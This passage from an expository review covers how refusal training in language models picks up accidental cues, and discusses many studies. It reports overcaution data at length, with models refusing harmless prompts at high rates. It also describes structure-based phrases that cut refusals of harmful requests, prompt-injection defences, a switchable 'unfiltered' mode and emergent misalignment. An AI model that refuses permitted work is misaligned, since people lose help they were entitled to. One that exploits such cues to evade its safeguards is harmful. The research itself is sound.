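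Sentence structure can also be a cue, and it is harder to see than a date or a word. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that models can rely on it in place of subject matter. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on facts from areas such as geography and the arts, and gave each kind of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 92% of the facts correctly in the familiar structure but only 51% in a structure borrowed from another area. The 13-billion-parameter model was 93% accurate whether the researchers replaced words with synonyms or with antonyms that spoiled the meaning. Structure alone was not enough, since accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% when random words filled the same grammatical slots.

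This kind of cue can affect refusals. Shaib and colleagues added phrases modelled on a training task without refusals to 1,000 harmful requests, and in the most extreme case an OLMo-2 model's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%. They attribute the drop to sentence structure. Phrases with the same structure but different words lowered the rate less, to about 36% with synonyms, 19.5% with antonyms and 21.5% with random words, so the exact wording seems to have mattered too. They also tested GPT-4o but could not confirm what data it had trained on, and they did not test reasoning models.

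### What the curves show in a refusal run

Liu and colleagues looked for shortcuts during refusal training itself. In September 2026 they published measurements from a reinforcement learning run on a reasoning model, along with a remedy called DeShortcut-Align. They tracked four curves:

| Curve | What it measures | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | How well responses score in training | Rose fast over about 40 steps, then stayed near its maximum of 1 | A model with the norm would score just as well |
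| Template gap | Resistance to harmful prompts with the chat template, minus resistance without it | Widened until about step 40, then narrowed | The gap also narrows if the model refuses more of everything |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless prompts that the model does not fully answer | Kept rising until about step 100 | Too few harmless prompts in training |
| Policy-gradient loss | Rough size of the remaining learning signal | Shrank sharply after about step 100 | Equal rewards within each group, whatever rule earned them |

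They read the curves as three phases. In the first 40 steps or so, the model learns to refuse when it sees the template. From then until about step 100, it relies more on alarming words, and after that the learning signal is too weak to correct it. These phases are an interpretation of the measured curves, and the step counts are specific to this set-up, which used small batches and a few hundred prompts.

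The evidence for the template phase is fairly good. The template gap is the difference in resistance with and without the template, averaged over three collections of harmful prompts, so it can widen only if the template affects resistance. But it may not measure only a refusal shortcut. In one example, a safety-trained model refused to write fake reviews with the template and complied without it. Its reasoning without the template began as if it were continuing the user's message. When the markers that separate user from assistant are missing, a model may fail to identify whose request it is answering, which is a different fault from treating the template as a reason to refuse.

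Evidence for the word phase is weaker, because rising over-refusal and a narrowing gap would also appear in a model that was starting to refuse nearly everything. To check, Liu and colleagues took 150 harmful prompts and had a model write a harmless counterpart to each, using the same sensitive words. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model resisted 98.67% of the harmful prompts and wrongly refused 94.67% of the harmless ones. It still solved 91.8% of a set of maths problems, so it was not refusing everything. But the check included no harmless prompts on the same topics without the sensitive words, so it cannot show whether the model was reacting to the words or to the topics.

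A weak learning signal is a warning when over-refusal is also high, because the model then has a fault that its training can no longer correct. A weak signal alone is not evidence of a shortcut, since any model that earns full reward on every prompt will stop learning, including one that refuses for the right reason. The loss is only a rough guide to the strength of the signal. Because the rewards in each group are centred on their average, the loss can be close to zero even when the gradient is not. A developer would learn more from the share of groups in which the rewards differ, and from over-refusal measured on prompts outside the training set.

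### A heuristic explanation

Liu and colleagues explain the three phases with a simplified model that they call heuristic. In it, the prediction is a weighted sum of the intent C, which varies a lot between prompts, and the cues S, which hardly vary. Updates to the weight on S are therefore less noisy, so training adjusts that weight first. When the target responses differ, as solutions to maths problems do, a near-constant cue cannot produce them, and the remaining error forces the model to learn more. But refusals are nearly identical, so once S is enough to produce the standard refusal, the error disappears, and so does the gradient for C.

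The argument fits the template well, but it does not explain a shortcut based on words. The model cannot use a cue that barely varies to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Such a cue can only push the model towards refusing all of them, which earns full reward if the training prompts are all harmful. Liu and colleagues do not state whether the ordinary runs included harmless prompts. If they did not, much of the over-refusal can be explained without a shortcut, because nothing in training penalised it.

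### Weakening the two cues

DeShortcut-Align starts by finding the words that most affect a refusal. It masks one token of a harmful prompt at a time and measures how the probability of the refusal changes. For token xᵢ and prompt format m, the token sensitivity score is

TSS_m(xᵢ) = | (1/|A|) Σₜ [log π_θ(yₜ | X_m with xᵢ masked, r, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_θ(yₜ | X_m, r, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)] |,

where y is the refusal, A is the set of its token positions and r is the reasoning that the model wrote before it. If masking a word lowers the average log-probability of the refusal's tokens from −0.2 to −0.9, the word scores 0.7. The final score is the average over three formats: the bare request, the request in a basic template and the request in a full template with instructions for reasoning.

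A high score shows that a word influences refusal, but doesn't establish that the model is using a shortcut, because the word may well be what makes the request harmful. In a request for insider-trading information, the high-scoring tokens included "unpublished" and "reveal", but also "Begin" and a fragment of "windfalls". Because the score is an absolute value, it doesn't distinguish words that encourage refusal from words that discourage it. The method also keeps the reasoning fixed, so it misses any effect a word has by changing the reasoning, which may already contain the decision to refuse.

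GPT-4o then writes a harmless prompt that contains up to 15 of the high-scoring tokens. The insider-trading request became a question about presenting research on market dynamics at a conference. Another model writes a helpful answer, and the pair goes into the training data. For supervised fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues added 627 such prompts to 1,000 harmful ones. In reinforcement learning, a refusal of a harmless prompt receives no reward, and a helpful answer receives only half the reward unless it acknowledges why the request might look risky. This condition seems likely to produce needless caveats.

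Randomly chosen words give much of the benefit of carefully selected ones. In supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model, harmless prompts built around high-scoring tokens cut over-refusal from 48.7% to 28.0%. Prompts built around randomly chosen tokens cut it to 35.3%, almost two-thirds of that improvement, but resistance to harmful prompts fell further than it did with the high-scoring tokens.

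The method treats the template differently. It runs each harmful prompt a second time with the template hidden from the model's attention, and trains the model to give the same response. If X′ is the prompt with the template hidden, the loss for supervised fine-tuning is

L = −log π_θ(y | X) − α log π_θ(y | X′), with α = 0.5.

Reinforcement learning adds a similar term, but only for responses that a judge scored above 0.8, so that the model does not learn to repeat bad ones. This consistency loss makes the template matter less, but it does not teach the model what harm is.

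### Results on the 7B and 14B models

The main tests used three reasoning models: Qwen3-4B and two larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The table covers the two larger models. Resistance is averaged over three collections of harmful prompts, and the reasoning score over tests of maths, coding and general knowledge.

| Model and training | Resistance with template | Resistance without template | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
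|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised | 90.2% | 77.4% | 48.7% | 62.1 |
| 7B, supervised, DeShortcut-Align | 86.1% | 82.5% | 33.7% | 62.8 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 63.9 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning, DeShortcut-Align | 97.1% | 93.4% | 31.0% | 65.8 |
| 14B, supervised | 95.4% | 87.8% | 45.0% | 67.5 |
| 14B, supervised, DeShortcut-Align | 88.6% | 84.7% | 22.7% | 70.3 |
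| 14B, reinforcement learning | 99.5% | 87.9% | 42.3% | 73.9 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning, DeShortcut-Align | 95.0% | 91.3% | 20.3% | 76.6 |

Over-refusal fell a lot in every comparison, and reasoning scores rose slightly. The template results are less impressive than the headline figure of a gap up to 72% smaller. A gap can shrink because the model resists more harmful prompts without the template or because it resists fewer with it. In the 7B model with reinforcement learning, resistance without the template did not change, and the gap shrank only because resistance with it fell. In the 14B model with supervised fine-tuning, resistance fell in both conditions. In the other two comparisons, resistance without the template rose. The 7B reinforcement learning run is still a good trade for most uses, because it more than halved over-refusal without lowering resistance when the template was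 absent. But a developer should report the resistance rates with and without the template, not only the difference between them.

The most informative experiments removed one part of the method at a time. Using the contrastive prompts without the consistency loss cut over-refusal in the 7B reinforcement learning run to 28.7%, but doubled the template gap from 6.5 to 12.9 points. With the consistency loss alone, the gap fell to 2.6 points and over-refusal stayed at 70.0%. During the full method's own run, the gap first climbed to about 65 points and fell only after the consistency loss took effect. A model that can no longer rely on words seems to rely more on the template. These are mostly single runs, and a smaller model's gap varied by a few points between random seeds, but the 6.4-point increase without the consistency loss is larger than that.

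On the 150 matched pairs, DeShortcut-Align cut wrong refusals from 94.67% to 32.67% and left resistance to the harmful prompts almost unchanged. The same procedure wrote the harmless prompts for both training and testing, so some of that gain may reflect familiarity with their style. The method also adds no harmful prompts that lack alarming words, and a model that judges prompts by such words would give dangerous help on those. It is some reassurance that resistance to three automated attacks rose from 92.7% to 97.7% after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model does not rely on secondary shortcuts, which is too strong, since an attack can fail without touching the cue a model depends on. Among their limitations, they list cues they did not address, such as text position, response style and quirks of a particular data set. The method can weaken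 a cue only after someone has found it, and harmless phrases that have become refusal triggers may be spread across a whole training set.

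## Checking refusal data for accidental cues

A developer can look for such phrases before training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* gives the example of a harmful training prompt that asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine users of a product. The reason to refuse is the deception, but the prompt also contains a polite request for help, a video and a product endorsement, and the training data pairs the refusal with those too. A shop owner who wants an honest product video would use many of the same words. The paper calls a harmless part of a harmful prompt a refusal trigger if it comes to elicit refusal by itself.

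An audit for such triggers can go as follows:

1. Compare the refused prompts with the answered ones on features that have nothing to do with harm, such as length, punctuation and source.
2. Remove the harmful part of each refused prompt, keep everything else, and read what remains.
3. Give these remainders to the model before and after refusal training, along with unrelated harmless prompts, and compare the refusal rates.
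4. If refusals of the remainders have risen, add closely matched harmless prompts with helpful answers.
5. Train again, then measure both over-refusal and harmful compliance on prompts from sources that played no part in the audit.

### Differences that have nothing to do with harm

Developers often take harmful prompts from one collection and ordinary ones from another, so any writing habit specific to one collection can become a cue. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated standard harmful and harmless collections with 84% to 100% accuracy, using a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. That accuracy alone is weak evidence of accidental cues, because harmful prompts naturally use words such as "bomb" more often.

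In their next, more worrying experiment, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then tested classifiers trained on a model's activations for the original prompts. These classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the cleaned prompts from two of the collections, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. So the classifiers had relied heavily on how people phrase harmful test prompts. Refusal training on the same collections could use the same signal, although this experiment tested classifiers rather than refusals.

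A stricter check ignores the words in the prompts. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) does this for a different classification problem, fitting a logistic regression to 27 features such as sentence length, punctuation and line breaks. If a similar classifier can separate refused prompts from answered ones, the data contains a cue other than harm. Testing the features one at a time then shows which ones separate the prompts. Some cues are easy to remove, such as curly quotation marks that appear in only one collection.

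Records of how a data set was built are also worth checking. In *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026), a classifier given only fields such as the source data set and the template family predicted whether part of a dialogue was harmful, productive or neutral with a score of 0.9946, where 1 is perfect. Models aren't trained on those fields. But a classifier given only single words and word pairs also scored above 0.92, which means surface wording alone predicted much of the label.

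Prompts from the same source are therefore a poor test of a repair. Wang and colleagues' activation classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the collections they were trained on, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) likewise reports that a simple classifier could identify the data set a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and that 28% of the 50 features that mattered most for detecting malicious prompts were shortcuts. The researchers found the shortcuts by leaving out one whole data set at a time and checking which features were still useful.

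A cue in the data may also be harmless. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) examined multiple-choice questions whose right answers came from real documents and whose wrong answers came from a language model. A surface classifier did slightly better than chance at telling them apart. Xin then trained one small model on the original questions and another on a version with every option rewritten, and the first relied no more on the cue than the second. This is weak evidence, because each model had a single run of 60 steps and answered fewer than a third of the original questions correctly, when guessing would give a quarter. Still, it's a good reason to test a trained model before repairing the data. Xin also read ten of the coding questions and found that each wrong answer was the right one with a single token changed, which the data set's description had not mentioned.

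### Removing the harmful part

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* automates the second and third steps of the audit. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in a harmful prompt, then rewrites the prompt with as few changes as possible to keep those events and remove the harm. The researchers send the new prompt back to GPT-4o and try again if GPT-4o does not answer helpfully. For example, a prompt about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office became one about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office "legally and securely".

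Those added words make the test slightly easier because they give the model a reason to help. If GPT-4o refuses a harmless remainder during the check, the method discards it, even though it may contain the kind of trigger the audit is looking for. A person should read at least some of the discarded remainders.

The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses anything. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each remainder at three increasing distances from the original, to see how far the refusals would spread:

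| Test prompt | Refused before fine-tuning | Refused after training on refusals alone (α = 1) | Refused after training with ordinary prompts mixed in (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Up to one element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any number of elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

α is the weight on the refusal examples, so at α = 0.2 most of the weight is on helpful answers. Even then, the model refused 71.4% of prompts after their harmful content was removed.

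Some of the 71.4% may come from a model that refuses nearly everything, so the figure can't be read as the share of prompts with a learned trigger. In the same study, the same kind of model, trained with ordinary prompts mixed in, also refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, which have nothing in common with burglary. The third step of the audit therefore needs unrelated prompts for comparison. The decline down the last column is better evidence of triggers. Rewording made almost no difference, so the model had not just memorised strings, while dropping the filing cabinet and the rest of the original content removed more than a third of the refusals.

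*Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers an explanation for this decline. Training on a prompt x with response y also changes the probability of y for another prompt x′, roughly in proportion to a similarity K between the two:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

K is large when training on either of two prompts would change the model's weights in similar ways. The researchers compared 25 harmful prompts with 25 that only sound harmful, and K stayed high throughout fine-tuning. Refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt also rose together. For part of the run, the model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form. On this account, training a model to refuse a harmful prompt also makes it more likely to refuse any prompt it represents similarly, and ordinary fine-tuning does little to separate those representations.

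### Adding matched prompts with answers

The remedy in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* is to turn the remainders into training prompts with helpful answers. The researchers made 248 of these and compared them with about 22,000 general prompts from Alpaca, a widely used instruction data set. The results for Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning were:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | With 22,000 general prompts | With 248 matched prompts |
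|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of general user questions | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusal of school maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusal of harmless requests modelled on harmful ones | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Refusal of hard over-refusal prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Compliance with harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Compliance with harmful prompts (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

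The matched prompts did much better than a collection almost 90 times as large, seemingly because they were closer to the triggers. When the researchers made the training prompts from rewrites that could drop one element, refusals of general user questions rose from 21.1% back up to 54.6%. With the loosest rewrites, refusals reached 60.3%, slightly worse than with the 22,000 general prompts. This fits the earlier finding that the number of counterexamples matters more than their share of the data, but it also shows that they must really be counterexamples. DeShortcut-Align uses the same idea but builds its harmless prompts around individual words.

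The paper overstates how well the remedy works, however. It says the matched data brings refusals below their level before fine-tuning, but in the main comparison, which covers five tests on each of two models, refusals rose in nine of the ten cases and stayed at zero in the other. Qwen2.5, the second model, still refused 75% of the harmless requests modelled on harmful ones, up from 6%. Refusals did fall below the starting level on one test under reinforcement learning and on one under a variant of supervised fine-tuning. A fairer summary is that matched prompts prevent much of the over-refusal that refusal training causes, but not all of it.

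They also reduce safety. Compliance with harmful prompts on SORRY-Bench was 8.0%, compared with 1.4% when the general prompts were used. With reinforcement learning it was 25.3% against 8.2%, which many developers would not accept. All of these figures come from keyword matching, which counts a response as compliance if it contains no phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", so some of the apparent compliance may be harmless evasion.

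The general prompts also seem to be an unusually weak baseline. A model just trained on 22,000 helpful answers should not refuse nearly every maths problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* used 20,000 prompts from the same Alpaca collection with 1,000 refusals, and its models refused a little over 20% of harmless but alarming prompts. The models and tests differ, but a developer whose existing mixture works tolerably should expect a smaller gain than the table shows.

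The rise in harmful compliance is at least consistent with the experiments on pairs of features, where models often still mishandled one of the two missing combinations when only the other was added. A developer should probably also add harmful prompts with unfamiliar wording, paired with refusals, though *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* did not try this.

### The apology as part of the problem

An audit should cover the responses as well as the prompts. Kim and Kim split the usual refusal into a stock apology (the statement) and an explanation (the rationale). They used a large Llama model to rewrite the refusals for the same 256 harmful prompts in several ways, then trained a separate model on each version.

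The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. XSTest's safe prompts are harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests.

| Content of the training refusals | Compliance on XSTest's safe prompts | Compliance on AdvBench | Compliance on MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
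| Statement only | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Rationale only | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Rationale that avoids naming the request | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Rationale that names the request | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Dropping the apology raised compliance with harmless requests from 0.39 to 0.71, and naming the request raised it further, to 0.80. For a prompt about counterfeiting, naming the request meant writing that counterfeiting money is illegal rather than that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. Both wordings give the same verdict, but the vaguer one could also be used to refuse a harmless question about money.

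Training on rationales alone reduced safety slightly. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct requests rose from 2% to 6% in the Llama model and from 0% to 6% in Mistral-7B. On four tests that include disguised harmful requests, the Llama model trained on rationales alone complied with 20% on average, compared with 21% for the one trained on statements and rationales. Larger safety sets sometimes gave worse results. With 512 safety examples, Mistral trained on rationales alone complied with 12% of MaliciousInstruct requests, compared with 3% when the statements were included.

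Kim and Kim ruled out some simple explanations. Rationales are longer than apologies, so they cut each rationale to its first sentence, which made the two nearly equal in length. Compliance on XSTest was 0.74, so length was not the cause. Models with 70 and 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Even without fine-tuning, compliance was 0.81 when the example refusals in the prompt contained only rationales, compared with 0.52 when the prompt used full refusals.

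When the safety set grew from 256 to 2,048 examples, compliance on XSTest fell from 0.48 to 0.16 for the model trained only on stock refusal statements, but stayed at about 0.70 for the model trained only on rationales. A developer who responds to a few harmful answers by adding thousands of identical apologies could make the model much less useful.

The apology's effect may come more from its regularity than from its meaning. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, and compliance on XSTest fell from 0.71 to 0.44, most of the drop seen with an apology. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained this way thanked the user, warned that plumbing can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. The model trained on rationales alone explained how to use epoxy putty. Presumably the first model had learned that a warning always follows "Thank you for asking!",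 so once it had written that phrase, it went on to write a warning.

A fixed opening is also easy to predict. On XSTest prompts, the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, averaged 0.25 with the opening statements and 0.84 without them. Simplicity bias would favour a crude cue for such a simple choice. Varying the phrase helped less than removing it. With 15 different apologies, compliance on XSTest rose from 0.39 to 0.55 in Llama but did not improve in Gemma-2-9B. In Mistral, compliance with the harmful prompts in AdvBench rose from 1% to 10%.

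Part of the gap between 0.39 and 0.71 in the main comparison may be due to the automatic judge, which was told to count any response containing an apology or caution as a refusal, even if it went on to help. For example, one model apologised for having no body before giving tips on shooting a goal in football, and Kim and Kim treat this as a failure to comply. The rule raises the measured refusal rate of models that have learned to apologise, and the check against human judgement used only answers from the model trained on rationales. The greeting result is less open to this objection, because thanking someone is not an apology.

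Adding rationales takes little work, since the developer can rewrite the responses without collecting new prompts. These rationales are much shorter than the explanations of values that some developers now train on. A model trained on them may discriminate better between prompts only because it no longer has an easy phrase to attach to a cue, so better discrimination does not prove that the model refuses because of the rationale.

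### The keyword experiment

Kim and Kim also tested directly whether a model can learn to associate refusal with a particular word. They chose five words, "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and 256 harmful prompts that contained them. In each of five training sets, they added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 responses whose prompts contained one chosen word. The other responses gave only the rationale. They then tested every model on 50 harmless questions for each word.

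This design supports a causal conclusion because the prompts and rationales are the same in every set. All the prompts are harmful, so harm cannot predict which responses have the statement, but the word can. The natural comparison is between the model with the statement attached to a word and the four models with it attached to other words. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Word in the harmless question | Compliance, no statements in training | Compliance, statement attached to another word (average of four models) | Compliance, statement attached to this word |
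|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

Attaching the statement to a word lowered compliance on harmless questions containing that word by 6 to 16.5 percentage points, with an average of about 11. Each figure comes from one run on 50 questions, so any one of them could easily be noise. But Kim and Kim repeated the experiment on three other models, and in all 20 combinations of model and word, compliance was lowest, or tied for lowest, in the version with the statement attached to that word. If the word made no difference, each combination would have about a one in five chance of this result.

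The "money" row shows why the middle column is necessary. Compliance fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was attached to "money", the largest apparent effect, but it also fell to 42% when the statement was attached to any other word. Only 6 of the 24 points, or three questions out of 50, are specific to "money". Kim and Kim write that performance on the other words stayed comparable, but in this row it did not.

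The same thing happened in Gemma and Qwen, where every variant did worse on "money" questions, and in three of the five Mistral variants. Perhaps harmful prompts about drugs and theft are often about money too, so a refusal tied to one topic spreads to the other. The model without statements may also have done well on these questions by chance, since every comparison uses the same single run of it. Either way, a developer who removes the apologies from prompts with one suspicious word should also test words that nobody suspected.

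The experiment shows that a word can become a cue for refusal when the reason for refusing doesn't help predict the response. In refusal data, the reason usually predicts the response as well as the word does, and the experiment doesn't show that a model would rely on the word in that case.

### Position, trigger words and topic

Accidental cues can include position as well as wording. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for three kinds of cue in defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model has to process, such as a web page. They tested StruQ and SecAlign, which fine-tune a model to ignore such instructions. In the training data, the attacks tend to come late in the prompt and use a small set of phrases.

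The evidence for a position cue is good. Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. Mistral with the SecAlign defence failed to answer 1.1% of the general-knowledge questions when they came first and 89.6% when they came second. Without the defence, the rates were 2.7% and 2.3%. When given five questions in a row, Mistral with the StruQ defence answered the first every time, the second 61% of the time and the fifth 55% of the time. Li and colleagues interpret this as growing suspicion of later text. But most of the drop comes between the first and second questions, which looks more like a rule to answer one question and stop. They counted any response without a recognisable answer as a refusal, so their figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

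Their most quoted result, a 90% failure rate for Llama 3 with StruQ, is weaker evidence. The Llama prompts put the second question in a separate field for input data. StruQ trains a model to give instructions in such a field less authority, so the model may have been behaving as intended. The Mistral prompts don't have this problem because they put both questions in the same field.

The measured effect of trigger words depends on the comparison. Li and colleagues report that these words raise refusals by 40 to 50 percentage points, but only two of the systems show this, and both are external filters rather than fine-tuned models. LakeraGuard, for example, flagged 9.1% of one set of harmless prompts and 58.5% of another set that contained trigger words, but the two sets also differ in other ways. When the researchers deleted the trigger words from the second set, LakeraGuard still flagged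 47.7% of it, so the words account for only about 11 of the 49 points. For another filter, ProtectAIv2, deleting the words cut the rate from 53.9% to 23.8%, so they did cause most of its refusals. An audit should likewise compare the same prompts with and without the suspected cue.

Li and colleagues give little support for their claim that the defended models do badly on subjects missing from the defence data. They never compared familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones, and five of the six average accuracies they cite are the same as the averages from the position test, where the models often left the second question unanswered. To test for a topic cue, they would have needed single questions of equal difficulty, some on subjects in the defence data and some on subjects outside it.

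The position of harmful content is easy to check in a refusal data set. A developer can record where the harmful part of each prompt begins. If it nearly always comes last, the developer can add harmless prompts that end with a second ordinary request, paired with responses that answer both requests.

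## Training with deliberate markers, tags and system prompts

Developers put some cues in training data on purpose. They add markers to label harmful text or to switch a model between ways of responding, and sometimes they add an instruction during training that they plan to remove afterwards. The developer at least knows what the intended cue is, but it is harder to know what else the model will treat as the marker, or what it will do when the marker is missing.

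### Tags on harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added their marker during pretraining, before refusal training began. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that classifiers had scored for harm. They inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions amounting to 5% of the length of each unsafe passage, and left it out of safe passages.

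The model learns to predict this tag, which users never type, and a search procedure uses those predictions while the model writes. At each step, the procedure calculates how likely the tag is to come next after each possible continuation and discards the half where the tag is most likely. Of the remaining continuations, it keeps the most probable. The tag works more like a built-in harm detector than like a credential or a template, because the model has to work out from the text whether the tag belongs there.

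Fine-tuning a model on harmless data often erodes its safety training, so Maini and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning on school maths problems. The rate was about 8% when the tags were used in pretraining and about 30% when they appeared only in later instruction training. They conclude that the tags have to be introduced early. But the model with late tags seems to have had ordinary pretraining, while the other was also pretrained on rewritten harmful text, sample refusals and moral lessons. Those additions alone cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. The tags, probably together with the search procedure, account for the rest of the drop, which is still large.

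### When the label is missing

Labels can do harm if they are present in training but absent in use. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Each sequence of symbols came from one of 32 grammars, each made by choosing between two alternatives at each of five levels of rules. Half of the training sequences began with labels that revealed some or all of the five choices, and the other half began with uninformative tokens instead.

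The labels improved average prediction only when they were also present in the test. Without them, the average loss was about the same as for a model that had never seen a label, but this average hid a serious weakness. The researchers gave each model the start of a sequence and checked whether it could finish it grammatically:

| Labels in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 given | First 25 given |
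|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of the five levels | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five levels | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The likely cause is that the labels identified the grammar during training, so models trained with three or five levels of labels had less need to infer it from the first few symbols. After five symbols, classifiers trained on these models' activations could recover almost no information about which grammar had produced the sequence.

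By analogy, a model trained with a harm label in front of each request might do badly on short requests without one. The analogy is loose, since these experiments involved no requests or refusals. Still, it is worrying that the problem arose even though half of the training sequences had no informative labels. The harmfulness tag may carry less of this risk because the model has to predict it, whereas Higuchi and colleagues did not train their models to predict the labels.

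### Secret strings that switch refusal on

In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) made refusal depend on a marker. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model, write a safe and constructive response, an unfiltered response and a refusal for each of about 11,000 English safety prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on all three, with a different random string in the system prompt for each kind of response. The company that runs the model adds the string on its own server, so users never see it. For example, it could use the refusal string whenever a separate filter flags a prompt.

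The strings usually produced the intended behavior. Across five English test sets, the constructive string produced a safe and constructive response 95.8% of the time, and the refusal string produced a refusal 88.6% of the time. The unfiltered string, meant for internal testing, produced an unsafe response 67.8% of the time.

With the refusal string, however, the model refuses whether or not there is a reason to. It refused 84% of XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, so it must have refused at least 70% of the harmless ones. This is intended, and it is acceptable if the filter that chooses the string is accurate. But then the filter applies the norm and the model only follows a cue. As with OpenAI's verified access, the important decision happens outside the conversation.

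A server fault could send the wrong string or none. Si and colleagues tested both cases on a version of the model trained in English and Chinese. They gave two points for a safe and constructive response, one for a refusal and none for an unsafe response. The English average was 97.5% of the maximum with the right string, 94.0% with no system prompt and 90.8% with a random string. The score does not show whether the lost points came from refusals or from unsafe answers.

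They attribute this safe fallback to Qwen's original training. But the original model scored only 78.3%, so much of the safety probably came from the constructive examples, which affected the model even without their string. The unfiltered examples could also affect the model without their string, and a developer should check for that before putting such a mode into a public model.

### Asking for the fault during training

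Inoculation prompting uses a marker to contain unwanted behavior when training data teaches it along with something useful. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removes the instruction after training. Two papers introduced the method in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish maths answers written in capital letters. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered ordinary questions mostly in English, but often in capitals.

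They explain that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. As in the 1,000-prompt example, a response pulls less on the weights when the model already gives it a high probability. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary English question and 0.95 after an instruction to speak Spanish. If the choice of language were a single decision, the initial pull towards Spanish would be 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. The model still learns the capitals because they are surprising with or without the instruction.

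This account predicts that the instruction has to describe the behaviour to work, and the experiments mostly support this. For a model trained on insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors did not.

Insecure code became a standard test because training on it can cause emergent misalignment. This is when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced the general bad behaviour in three data sets by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

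In the other paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment much closer to the problem of accidental cues. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambience had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. During training only, they added instructions to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambience. The best of these instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the cue. Instructions about a different feature did much worse.

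A developer could try the same thing with refusals. If every refused prompt in an old data set contains alarming words, the developer could add an instruction to the training prompts to refuse anything that contains such words. The model might then refuse more selectively once the instruction is removed. Neither paper tried this, and, as with DeShortcut-Align, the developer would have to find the cue first.

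Small changes in wording can also weaken the method. In an experiment on models that agree too readily with users, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" at the start of one instruction made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest testing candidate instructions on the model before training it. In four of five cases, the instructions that brought out the fault most strongly before training also tended to suppress it best afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

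### Models that pass the standard tests

A fault that disappears when the instruction is removed may return when the instruction is restored. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation prompting and two more ordinary remedies: diluting bad data with good data, and fine-tuning on good data afterwards. Many of their models behaved well on standard questions but badly on prompts that resembled the training data.

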